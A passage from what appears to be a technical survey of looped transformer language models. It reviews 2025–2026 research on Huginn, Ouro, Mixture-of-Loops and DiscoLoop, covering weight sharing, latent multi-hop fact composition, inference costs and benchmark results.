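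A fairer test would hold the number of weights and the training data constant and change only the shape of the network. Merrill and Sabharwal's shuffling experiment comes close, because they also trained 6-layer models of different widths. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so 6 layers of width 1,024 have about as many weights as 24 layers of width 512. According to their fitted curves, the wide model can track about 30 shuffles and the deep one about 310. Depth clearly helps on this task, but the task requires no stored facts, so the deep model doesn't have to learn a second copy of anything in its upper layers.

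## 2025 to 2026: language models pretrained with looped layers

Looping adds serial depth without adding weights, and every loop can use the same copy of a stored fact. Researchers nevertheless left it out of most language models. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) say this is mainly because looped models predict ordinary text less well than models of the same depth with separate layers, but they found that looping does much better on reasoning tasks. Two larger looped models followed in 2025, Huginn with 3.5 billion weights and Ouro with 1.4 or 2.6 billion.

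### Looped layers against separate layers

Saunshi and colleagues compared three designs:

- a looped model, which runs a block of k layers L times
- a shallow model, which runs k layers once and so has the same number of weights
- a deep model with k × L separate layers, which has the same serial depth and computation as the looped model but L times the layer weights

On small tasks that need many steps but very little stored knowledge, the looped models did about as well as the deep ones. When models had to add 32 three-digit numbers without intermediate steps, a single layer got 0% right, the same layer looped 12 times got 99.6%, and 12 separate layers got 100%. In another task, models had to follow a chain of 32 jumps through a sequence of letters. One layer got 49% right, one layer looped six times got 99.5%, and six separate layers got 99.6%.

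Language models need both, so Saunshi and colleagues trained models of up to 24 layers and 1 billion weights on 250 billion tokens of text. They grouped their tests by what each requires. Closed-book questions test recall of facts stored in the weights, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The "reasoning primitives" are short puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", where the answer is 2. All columns except perplexity show accuracy in percent.

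| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Closed-book | Open-book | Math word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, 2 loops | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, 6 loops | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

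At equal weights, looping improved every score. At equal depth, the separate layers won on perplexity, closed-book questions and open-book questions, and the looped models won on the reasoning primitives. Saunshi and colleagues express this as the share of the gap between the shallow and deep models that looping closes:

share = (looped − shallow) / (deep − shallow)

With 12 layers, looping closes (9.3 − 8.2) / (11.2 − 8.2), or 37%, of the gap to the deep model on closed-book questions. On reasoning primitives the figure is 131%, because the looped model outscored the deep one. A latent two-hop question about stored facts requires both recalling facts and chaining them, and none of these test groups isolates that combination.

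Two variants narrowed the gap on closed-book questions. One looped only the middle four layers, four times, and ran the first four and last four once. With half the deep model's layer weights, it scored 11.0% on closed-book questions, against the deep model's 11.2%. The other kept separate weights for all 24 layers, but its training rewarded similarity between each block of four layers and the next. It had the same depth, computation and nominal number of weights as the ordinary 24-layer model, and about the same perplexity, but it scored 36.4% rather than 29.3% on math word problems and 12.5% rather than 11.2% on closed-book questions. Making layers similar therefore seems to help with reasoning even when it saves no weights, although a weaker version of the reward lowered the score on the reasoning primitives.

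### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn on about 800 billion tokens, with a design that also loops only the middle layers. Two layers, the prelude P, turn the prompt x into a set of vectors e. A core R of four layers then runs r times, and two final layers, the coda C, produce the prediction p:

e = P(x)

s_0 = random numbers

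s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)) for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

With 32 loops, this makes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence from only eight distinct ones.

The core receives e again in every loop so that looping doesn't erase the influence of the prompt. Suppose the state is a single number, and each loop halves it and adds e. With e = 1, a starting state of 0 becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. A starting state of 10 becomes 6, then 4, then 3, and also approaches 2. With e = 3, both approach 6. The end point here depends on the prompt and not on the random start. If the core only halved the state, every prompt would end at 0.

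During training, Geiping and colleagues chose the number of loops at random, averaging about 32 but occasionally far more, so that the model would work with different numbers of loops. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

The first two training attempts failed. In the first, the hidden states at all positions became nearly identical, so the model could no longer tell tokens apart. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so its predictions were equally good after 1 loop and after 32. Rearranging the normalization steps and lowering the learning rate by a factor of ten fixed both problems.

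The finished model's accuracy, in percent, rises with the number of loops:

| Loops | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 18.6 | 84.8 |
| 8 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 22.0 | 91.5 |
| 16 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 24.0 | 93.6 |
| 32 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 38.8 | 93.5 |

Accuracy on SciQ, which tests scientific facts, levels off early as loops are added, while accuracy on the other benchmarks keeps improving. But guessing would score 25% on all four, and after four loops the model scores below that on two of them. The model rarely stopped that early in training, so part of the improvement may just come from reaching the number of loops it was trained for.

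A better control is a twin that Geiping and colleagues trained on the same data with a single pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn scored 9.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and the twin scored 1.8%. On SciQ, Huginn scored 80.6% and the twin 73.2%. The two models have the same number of weights, but Huginn ran 132 layers and the twin ran eight. Geiping and colleagues did not train an ordinary model of equal depth or computation. They estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion weights. OLMo 2, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on five times as much text, beat Huginn on all eight standard benchmarks they report.

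Huginn also seems to store relatively few facts. Its OpenBookQA score rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt supplied a relevant fact, roughly halving its gap with OLMo 2. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the model has less capacity to memorize facts but more capacity to reason about its context.

### Does Huginn work through steps?

The GSM8K scores above come from tests in which Huginn could write out its reasoning. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told the model to give only the final answer and varied the number of loops. Accuracy was 3.1% with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning, it is 25% to 38%, depending on how strictly answers are read from the text. Extra loops therefore did very little to replace written steps.

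Lu and colleagues also looked for intermediate results inside the model. They used problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7, and decoded the hidden state after each loop into a ranking of possible next tokens. Both numbers rose in the ranking together within the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked higher, whereas a model working in steps should bring 6 to the top first and 7 later. Around the sixth loop, the two swapped places in most examples, which they think could mean that the model re-evaluates its answer.

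The evidence against stepwise reasoning is limited. Huginn answers only 19% of such problems correctly, and 67 questions remained after Lu and colleagues removed wrong answers and results longer than one digit. The decoded output also depended on the decoder, as one produced words such as "friendships" and another produced digits from the same state in the last layer of the core. Lu and colleagues say latent reasoning may be present in a form their tools did not detect.

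### Ouro and its exits

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. All of Ouro's layers loop, with no prelude or coda. The final models loop four times, and the same output step produces a prediction from the state after each loop.

A small added unit, the exit gate, gives a probability λ_t of stopping after loop t. The probability that the model stops at loop t and not before is

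p_t = λ_t · (1 − λ_1) · … · (1 − λ_(t−1))

and the last loop takes whatever probability is left. Training minimizes

loss = Σ p_t · ℓ_t − β · H(p)

where ℓ_t is the prediction error after loop t and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal.

If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 for the first three loops, the stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. If the prediction errors are 3.0, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1, their weighted sum is 2.42. The entropy is 1.33, so with β = 0.05 the loss is 2.42 − 0.07 = 2.35.

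Without the entropy term in Ouro's loss, the gate would collapse to always using the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so training shifts probability toward them, which gives them more of the training signal and improves them further. Graves's halting mechanism, which Universal Transformers used, penalizes extra steps, but Ouro's loss favors neither early nor late stopping.

In use, the model stops looping once the summed probabilities pass a chosen threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 stops it after loop 2. Zhu and colleagues also trained the gate separately to stop when another loop would hardly reduce the error. After this training, the smaller Ouro scored about 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% with four.

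Zhu and colleagues began training with 24 layers and eight loops, but the error spiked and the training signal oscillated. After 3 trillion tokens, they cut the loops to four and continued with two models. One kept the 24 layers and became the 1.4-billion-weight Ouro. They duplicated the other's layers to make 48, and it became the 2.6-billion-weight Ouro. Looping 48 layers four times runs 192 layers in sequence, the same as looping 24 layers eight times, but with twice the layer weights.

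### What the loops add

Accuracy rises steeply over the first loops and falls when the model runs more loops than it did in training. The OlympiadBench row, a set of competition problems, is for a version of Ouro that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned to write long reasoning.

| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Ouro 1.4B | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% |
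| MMLU, Ouro 2.6B | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| OlympiadBench, Ouro 2.6B | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 69.2% | 39.3% |

Zhu and colleagues report that Ouro matches ordinary models two to three times its size. Ouro 2.6B scored 90.9% on a set of competition math problems and Qwen3 8B scored 62.3%, with both models writing out their reasoning. But running 2.6 billion weights four times takes about as much computation as running 10 billion once, which is more than Qwen3 8B needs. The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

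The paper argues that loops help models use facts but not store them. Its first experiment tested storage by training small models, with and without loops, on invented biographies and estimating how many bits each had learned. Models with four loops and models without loops both stored about 2 bits per weight, so looping added no capacity.

The test of using facts was arithmetic modulo 23, where results wrap around after 22. The model had to evaluate a nested expression such as (a × b) + (c − d) without writing intermediate results. The table shows accuracy for expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations.

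| Model | Serial depth | 10 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 12 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 3 layers, run once | 3 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, 4 loops | 12 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, run once | 6 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, 2 loops | 12 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |

On this task, looped models outperform unlooped models with the same number of weights in every comparison. The looped three-layer block also outperforms 12 separate layers at equal depth, by 57 points on the longest expressions. Zhu and colleagues searched over learning rates and report the best of three runs for each model. The task suits looping because every step uses the same small set of arithmetic rules, which fits in a few layers.

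Their multi-hop test is closer to the two-hop problem. They trained on 2.5% to 25% of the 800,000 possible three-hop questions in the invented world of Yao and colleagues. A six-layer model looped four times needed fewer training questions than the same six layers run once. It also learned faster than an ordinary 24-layer model, which has the same serial depth and computation.

The comparison at equal depth is less certain. With 120,000 training questions, the 24-layer model was not significantly better than the six-layer one. This surprised Zhu and colleagues, who suggest chance or poor tuning as the cause and call for more experiments. With 100,000 questions, the 24-layer model did beat the model with two loops, which has half its depth.

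The test also can't show whether looping solves depth-local storage, though doing so could be its greatest advantage. Each fact in the invented world belongs to only one hop, so an ordinary model needs only one copy of it. The test instead measures how efficiently models learn in-distribution composition.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the same pattern on MMLU by comparing Ouro's accuracy after one loop and after four. Accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics and only from 36% to 39% in global facts, as they expected. But it also roughly doubled in management, psychology, and government and politics, which depend heavily on knowledge, and rose only from 27% to 36% in abstract algebra. The output after one loop is also a poor stand-in for an ordinary model, because training optimized Ouro's layers to run four times.

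On the theoretical side, they prove that a looped layer can combine links given in the prompt with links stored in its weights. If D is the length of the longest chain it has to follow, the layer needs

loops = 1 + ⌈log2 D⌉

so a chain of eight links takes four loops. As in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each loop doubles the length of the connections it knows. The proof allows attention to later tokens and replaces normalization with an exact threshold, and ordinary language models have neither.

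### Equal weights and equal computation

On broad benchmarks, the advantage of looping disappears when the comparison model has the same depth. Zhu and colleagues trained looped models of several sizes on 20 billion tokens, along with ordinary models that had two, four or eight times as many separate layers to match the loops. The ordinary models had the higher average score in every case, by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points against two loops and 2.5 to 3.9 points against four. They also have several times as many layer weights, so they can store more, and a short training run may not show how much loops help later in training. But the result agrees with Saunshi and colleagues' finding for perplexity and closed-book questions.

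*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a related design, where the network passes a high-level state from each token to the next. Inserting a "thought token" after each word token makes L layers run twice per word, which matches the number of layers run by a model with 2L layers. The thought token gave 67% of the gain from doubling the layers in a 16-layer model and 81% in a 20-layer one, with about 48% fewer weights than the doubled models. Reusing layers gave better results per weight, but separate layers predicted text slightly better for the same amount of computation.

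### What looping costs

Each extra loop is another full pass through the shared layers, so the model takes longer to produce each token. The loops for a single token must run one after another, even with more hardware.

Looping also multiplies the attention cache. While a model generates text, it saves the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In a looped model these differ from loop to loop. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the size of the full cache as

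2 · T · L · d numbers per token

for T loops, L layers and states of d numbers. For the smaller Ouro, this is 2 × 4 × 24 × 2,048, or about 393,000 numbers. At two bytes each, a 4,096-token prompt takes 3.2 gigabytes, compared with 0.8 for the same layers without loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) considers this overhead a serious obstacle to running heavily looped models on small devices.

Looped states can also be unstable. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) notes that repeating a layer with unbounded output can make the state grow without bound. *Solve the Loop* (2026) adds that training memory grows with the number of loops, which has to be fixed in advance because accuracy drops beyond it. Ouro's abandoned eight-loop phase was unstable, and the model's accuracy also drops beyond the fixed number of loops.

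Variable numbers of loops also complicate later training. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, but fast text-generation software requires every token to take the same path through the network. When they generated text with four loops and trained on earlier exits, the mismatch prevented any gain. Using four loops throughout avoided the mismatch but didn't improve the model either.

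### Training toward a fixed point

One answer is to train the loop so that its state settles. A fixed point is a state z* that another loop leaves unchanged:

z* = F(z*; x)

In the one-number example above, where the core halves the state and adds 1, the fixed point is 2. Once the state reaches that point, how it got there no longer matters, so the model can discard most of what it computed on the way.

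Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, used this to reduce the computation and memory that a Huginn-style model needs. They backpropagated through only the last few loops during training, and during generation they kept only the keys and values from each earlier token's last loop, which makes the cache three times smaller at five loops. They also trained a small network to predict the end state of the prompt directly. This made prompt processing up to 1.79 times faster but lowered average benchmark accuracy by 1.0 to 4.5 points.

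These savings depend on how the model was trained. In a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with a fixed number of loops and gradients passing through all of them, sharing the cache cut GSM8K accuracy from 50.6% to 21.2%. Training with random loop counts, as in Huginn, avoids this drop, but much of the training goes to depths that the model won't use. Huang and colleagues had the model learn which loop counts to train on, with an entropy term to keep them varied. With a shared cache, the resulting models' average score was within 0.4 points of their average with a full cache.

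Researchers disagree about whether Ouro stays accurate with a shared cache. Huang and colleagues cite a test in which its GSM8K accuracy collapsed, which they attribute to Ouro's states not approaching fixed points. Zhu and colleagues measured 78.9% accuracy both with the full cache and with only the last loop's, but they shared the cache only while generating new tokens. When they also shared it while processing the prompt, accuracy fell by more than 10 points, which may explain the conflicting results.

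Some 2026 designs stop looping when the state approaches a fixed point. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* halts when the state has settled, and *Solve the Loop* repeats its refinement step until the remaining change is small.

A model that answers a multi-hop question by working through a chain of facts has to change its state at each hop, so once the state at a position stops changing, further loops can't add a hop there. Lu and colleagues' GSM8K scores stayed flat between 32 and 256 loops, as one would expect if the states had already settled.

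### Letting a loop read earlier memory

In Huginn and Ouro, a loop passes on only its final state. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets loops read the attention memory of earlier loops. It presents several versions, which differ in what a loop can read. The work comes from ByteDance's Seed lab, as Ouro does, but from a separate group.

MoLT-R, the version built for accuracy, passes the final state to the next loop as usual, but also lets each layer attend to the keys and values that all layers of the previous loop made for the current token. In the 30-layer toy model, layer 5 of the second loop could then directly read layer 25's keys and values from the first loop at the same position. This resembles back attention, but it reaches later layers only at the current position, and it needs no new weights because it reuses existing keys and values.

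The version built for speed, MoLT-KV, starts every loop from the token embeddings. At each position, a loop reads the previous loop's output from earlier positions but not from that position. The model can therefore process a new token in a single pass that reads the stored output of the tokens before it, much as the Feedback Transformer does. A third version, U-MoLT, loops only the first half of the layers in this way and uses the second half to make the prediction.

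Lianghui Zhu and colleagues first measured the gains in 12-layer models with about 113 million weights:

| Model | Prediction error (lower is better) | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1 loop | 3.318 | 494 ms |
| Ordinary layers, 2 loops | 3.299 | 942 ms |
| MoLT-R, 2 loops | 3.284 | 1,029 ms |

The second loop lowers the error by 0.019 with the same number of weights but nearly doubles the training time. Reading the earlier loop's memory lowers the error by another 0.015 and adds about 9% to the training time. Both looped models have the same number of weights and loops, so this second reduction isolates the effect of the added memory.

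In larger models trained on 400 billion tokens, U-MoLT with two loops beat ordinary models of the same nominal size by 1.4 to 2.5 points, averaged over ten benchmarks, though the looped models again used more computation in training. The comparison did not include an ordinary model with twice the layers, so it does not show whether loops use the extra computation better than added layers would.

The single-pass method removes most of the extra time that looping adds to text generation. With a 4,096-token prompt and 64 generation steps, the small ordinary model took 1.00 seconds, its two-loop counterpart 1.97 seconds, and U-MoLT 1.00 seconds. On a test of 7,168 tokens, the single-pass and two-loop methods had almost the same prediction error. But the larger models' benchmark gains come from running both loops in full. None of the ten benchmarks is designed to test latent multi-hop recall.

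The single pass also limits which lookups the model can chain because, as in the Feedback Transformer, it gains depth only from one token to the next. If the bridge entity first appears at the last position, a MoLT-KV model discards it there at the start of the next loop. Huginn, Ouro and MoLT-R would carry it forward, but they must run every loop in turn.

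## 2026: whether looping improves two-hop and longer chains

In 2026, several groups tested looped transformers on questions that need two or more facts. Looping let small models trained from scratch combine facts that ordinary models of the same depth could not. How much it helped depended on how many multi-hop examples the training data contained and which words the model was trained to predict. The evidence on large pretrained models is thinner because the main test put the facts in the prompt.

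### Combining facts for the first time

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained looped models from scratch on invented facts and tested three abilities:

- in-distribution composition
- out-of-distribution composition, which they call systematic generalization
- depth extrapolation, or answering questions with more hops than any in training

The first two tests used a world of the same size as Wang and colleagues' and likewise kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training examples. Kohli and colleagues looped a four-layer block one, two, four or eight times. With one loop, which is an ordinary four-layer transformer, the model never succeeded on out-of-distribution questions. With two loops, it succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the training data. With four loops, it needed only about 2,000 passes and less total time, even though each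 pass took more computation.

The most informative control is an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which has the same depth and computation as two loops of four layers but twice the layer weights. Its out-of-distribution accuracy stayed at zero however long it trained. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights between the two halves of a network helped, and this result extends that finding to more loops.

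In the eight-layer model, the bridge entity also appeared later on out-of-distribution questions, from about layer 7 instead of layer 5 as on in-distribution ones. Wang and colleagues had found it at layer 5 for both kinds of question and attributed the out-of-distribution failures to facts missing from the upper layers. In Kohli and colleagues' model, a late first hop and missing facts may both have contributed. The looped model avoids both problems because its second loop starts again from the first layer with the same stored facts.

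### Chains longer than those in training

For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues used a smaller world of 200 entities and 10 relations, or 2,000 facts. Training began with single facts and two-hop questions. Each time a model reached 95% accuracy on new questions of the current length, they added questions one hop longer, so designs that learned more easily were trained on longer chains. Some models ran the same number of loops throughout training, and others ran a random number between two and eight.

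At test time, they also let the models run more loops than in training:

| Loops in training | Longest chain learned in training | Longest chain solved with extra loops | Same, when training stopped at 12 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops | 14 hops |
| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops | 19 hops |
| 2 to 8, chosen at random | 22 hops | above 24 hops | 19 hops |

With the number of loops used in training, every model struggled on chains longer than those it had learned. Extra loops helped, but only in models trained with more than four. The last column separates the effect of the loops from that of the training data. Among models trained on the same chains, one trained with eight loops still handled longer chains than one trained with six, but the random loop count had no advantage over a fixed eight. The random count helped by letting the model learn longer chains during training.

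When Kohli and colleagues summarize how far models of different sizes extrapolate, they count a chain length as "solved" if accuracy is at least 60%.

The training times suggest that the models learned one repeatable step. The model with random loop counts needed more than 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19. Each of the next three lengths took fewer than 8,000.

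They also trained ordinary transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers, matching the depths of a four-layer model looped two, four and six times. These deeper models learned longer chains than an ordinary four-layer model, which managed two or three hops, but shorter chains than looped models of the same depth. None could handle chains longer than those in its training data, and an ordinary model can't run extra layers when a question is harder.

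In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to answer 80-hop questions well, but they had learned to guess from the end of the chain. Swapping hidden states between two 60-hop questions showed that only the states near the last few relations affected the answer. In that version's world, several entities could lead to the same one through a given relation, so a long chain narrowed the possible answers until the last few relations almost determined the result. Kohli and colleagues then rebuilt the world so that no two entities lead to the same one through a given relation. A model can no longer use the last few relations to predict the answer unless it also knows which entity the chain had reached before them. The results in the table come from this second world.

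### How much depends on tuning

A matched control is fair only if both designs train well under the chosen settings. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, tested this on a task where the prompt lists 16 nodes in a cycle, in shuffled order, and asks which node one reaches after a given number of steps. They compared a four-layer block looped eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer, which has the same depth and eight times the weights. The table shows how many of five training runs learned the task at every distance from 1 to 15 steps.

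| Learning rate | Looped, 4 layers × 8 | Ordinary, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At the highest rate, looping looks indispensable. At the middle rate, the looped model's final result was almost no better, although it got there somewhat sooner. Looping made training succeed over a wider range of settings, which is a real benefit but smaller than the first row suggests. Neither design did well on a cycle of 32 nodes, where 15 steps can't be replaced by a shorter walk backward. The best looped run solved distances of up to six steps, the other two solved at most one step, and all three ordinary runs solved only one step.

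Kohli and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so better tuning might narrow the gap on long chains. Tuning seems less likely to fix ordinary models' failures on out-of-distribution questions. In the cycle task, every link is in the prompt, where any layer can read it, so the upper layers don't need their own copy of the facts.

### Why two loops can still fail

Fu and colleagues set a harder test than Kohli and colleagues'. They built two graphs, A and B, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The graphs use the same 50 relations but have no entities in common. The training data included all 10,000 single facts, but its 10,000 two-hop questions all came from graph A, so half of the facts never appeared in a combination, compared with 5% in the earlier experiment. New questions about graph A test in-distribution composition, and questions about graph B test out-of-distribution composition.

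A plain looped transformer that ran its block twice correctly answered 71.1% of the new questions about graph A but only 8.3% of those about graph B. An ordinary model with two separate copies of the block scored below 20% on graph A and about 0% on graph B. Looping helped, but the out-of-distribution problem remained almost unsolved.

The model seemed able to do both lookups. After the first loop, it gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 on both graphs. The same block also recalled every individual fact in one pass, so the second loop should have been able to find the answer.

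Fu and colleagues traced the failure to the form in which the bridge entity reaches the second loop. When the model learns that Bob's wife is Carol, the block receives "Bob" as a clean token embedding. In a two-hop question, the second loop instead receives the first loop's hidden state. That state only has to make the output layer score Bob above all other names, so it can contain much else. The cosine similarity between the state and the bridge entity's own embedding was only 0.33 on graph A and 0.27 on graph B. For graph B, training had never required the two to match, because its entities never served as bridges.

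They tested this explanation without any further training. Between the two loops, they moved the state at the first relation's position part of the way toward the embedding of its most likely token:

new state = (1 − α) · old state + α · embedding of the top token

Accuracy on graph B rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and accuracy on both graphs approached 100% with α around 0.5. This is strong evidence that the model had both facts but could not use the bridge entity in the form the first loop produced.

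### Passing on a token embedding

DiscoLoop makes this correction part of the architecture. After each loop except the last, it adds a decoded embedding to the hidden state at every position:

next input = H + α · Norm(Φ(H)), with Φ(H) = Σ_v p_v · W_v

H is the hidden state, p_v is the probability the model would give token v if it produced an output at that point, and W_v is that token's embedding. If the state after the first loop gives Bob a probability of 0.9 and Dave 0.1, Φ is 0.9 times Bob's embedding plus 0.1 times Dave's. The second loop receives Φ along with the full hidden state. The new step adds at most one more weight than the hidden state has dimensions.

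Fu and colleagues compared the three designs on symbols, on English sentences and on three-hop questions:

| Test | Ordinary, separate layers | Plain loop | DiscoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops, symbols, in distribution | under 20% | about 70% | near 100% |
| Two hops, symbols, out of distribution | about 0% | under 10% | near 100% |
| Two hops, English, in distribution | about 20% to 40% | about 90% | near 100% |
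| Two hops, English, out of distribution | about 0% | low | about 95% |
| Three hops, symbols, out of distribution | about 0% | about 0% | about 65% |

The plain loop and DiscoLoop share the same block, training data and number of loops, so the gap between them comes from the added embedding. The gap widens with a third hop, presumably because the model has to carry a bridge entity forward twice.

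The gain on ordinary text was much smaller. Fu and colleagues trained 440-million-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of web and math text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the plain looped model and 49.8% for a design that passes on the embedding but not the hidden state. They trained only one model per design and included no benchmark for latent two-hop recall, so the results don't show whether the remedy for two-hop questions also works in a language model.

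### Training on every word

One reason to doubt it is that Kohli and colleagues and Fu and colleagues trained their small models to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) rebuilt the two-graph task with sentences such as "a's r1's r2 is c", where a and c are entities and r1 and r2 are relations, and trained models both ways.

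In this format, the plain looped model, an ordinary eight-layer model and DiscoLoop all scored at most 1.2% on out-of-distribution questions under either kind of training, and below 32% in distribution. The plain loop may have failed partly because it saw too few examples. The training data had two two-hop sentences for each fact in graph A, whereas Kohli and colleagues' data had almost seven for every fact. But doubling the number to four didn't help. Real text may supply far fewer, if the estimate of 0.5 per fact that Zhang and colleagues cite is typical.

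DiscoLoop's failure seems to have a different cause. On a single fact, the first loop already produces the right answer at the last position. DiscoLoop then feeds that answer back to the same position, so the second loop can copy it. Single facts therefore no longer train the second loop to look anything up, and they are the only training data from graph B. When Zhang and Chen removed the feedback at the answer position, DiscoLoop reached 97% and 100% out of distribution in two runs on Fu and colleagues' symbolic format.

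The Baton looped models write the decoded bridge entity into a separate slot that only later positions can read, so the answer position can't copy its own first guess. The version that worked best also uses an extra set of hidden states to find the bridge entity. These states have no prediction targets of their own, so training on the next word doesn't interfere with finding it.

This version, trained only on answers, reached 99% accuracy out of distribution and stayed there. When Zhang and Chen replaced the embedding in the slot with the hidden state it came from, out-of-distribution accuracy never exceeded 3%, although the model still identified the bridge entity in at least 99.9% of questions. This result supports Fu and colleagues' explanation in a second architecture.

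When trained on every word, the same version peaked at 78% on average and fell to 49% by the end of training, with final results ranging from 14% to 86% across six runs. The model still recalled the single facts and wrote the correct bridge entity into its slot in most cases, but it lost the ability to do the second hop. In one set of runs, Zhang and Chen replaced the sampled next words with idealized probabilities, and the decline remained. It disappeared when they also stopped training the model on the words before the answer in two-hop sentences. They do not know how predicting those words damages the second hop.

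The experiment uses one sentence template and models of about 3 million weights, so it may exaggerate the problem. But it shows that a looped model can learn to combine unfamiliar facts and then lose the ability as training continues, which testing only at the end of training would miss.

### Two-hop questions in Ouro

Mu and Wang studied two-hop questions in the pretrained Ouro models, which run all their layers four times. Their prompts describe four people, four boxes and four colors in lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue". A two-hop question asks for the color in Bob's box. The matching one-hop questions ask which box Bob has, or what color is in box D. The model chooses among four options, so guessing gives 25%. Ouro can produce an answer after each loop:

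| Model | Question | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | Two-hop | 58.3% | 76.3% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Ouro 1.4B | Person to box | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ouro 1.4B | Box to color | 95.5% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Ouro 2.6B | Two-hop | 65.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Ouro 2.6B | Person to box | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ouro 2.6B | Box to color | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

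After the first loop, the model can nearly always do one hop but often fails at two. Later loops close this gap, so the gain comes from combining facts rather than from reading single facts better.

To find out what the later loops contribute, Mu and Wang saved the attention queries at the last position of the prompt in loop 3. A query determines which earlier positions the model reads from. They reran loop 1 with these queries in place of its own at every layer, leaving earlier positions unchanged. This repaired 89.8% of the errors that loop 3 corrects in the smaller model and 96.9% in the larger one. Queries from a different question repaired only 23.7% and 20.6%, about what guessing would give.

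So by loop 3 the last position has the query it needs, and the information it has to retrieve was mostly available in loop 1. In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept the last position's queries as they were in loop 1 throughout loops 2 to 4, and the entire gain from looping disappeared. Holding the values of the relevant fact lines fixed also removed the gain, so later loops need to update more than the queries.

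Mu and Wang also tested whether the late query looks up the bridge entity or simply points at the answer. They paired prompts in which the same person had different boxes and moved the query from one prompt to the other. If the query identifies box C, the model should name box C's color in the new prompt. It did so in 45% and 48% of cases, and repeated the old answer in only 13% and 8%. But in the larger model, 35% of the answers followed the position of a line in the prompt instead of the box named in it. The late query seems to carry a mixture of the bridge entity's identity and its location.

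These results have several limits as evidence about latent multi-hop recall:

- The facts are in the prompt. Ouro never has to recall them from its weights, so the experiment doesn't test whether looping overcomes depth-local storage.
- The effect shrinks on natural questions. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, late queries repaired 33.6% of the larger model's errors and another question's queries repaired 19.4%. On new questions the figures were 31.8% and 23.6%. In the smaller model there was no clear effect, at 7.4% and 6.3%.
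- In the smaller model, the repair only changes which of the four colors ranks highest. When asked to write the answer after loop 1, it produced no color at all, with or without the new queries. The larger model wrote the correct color in 89.6% of the cases tested.
- The comparison with ordinary models does not isolate looping. Late queries helped far less in two ordinary models, but those queries came from at most 16 layers deeper, while loop 3 of the smaller Ouro is 48 layers beyond loop 1. The models also differ in size and training.

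The two Ouro models are not independent tests either, since the larger one grew out of the smaller one's training.

### What a loop does with a chain

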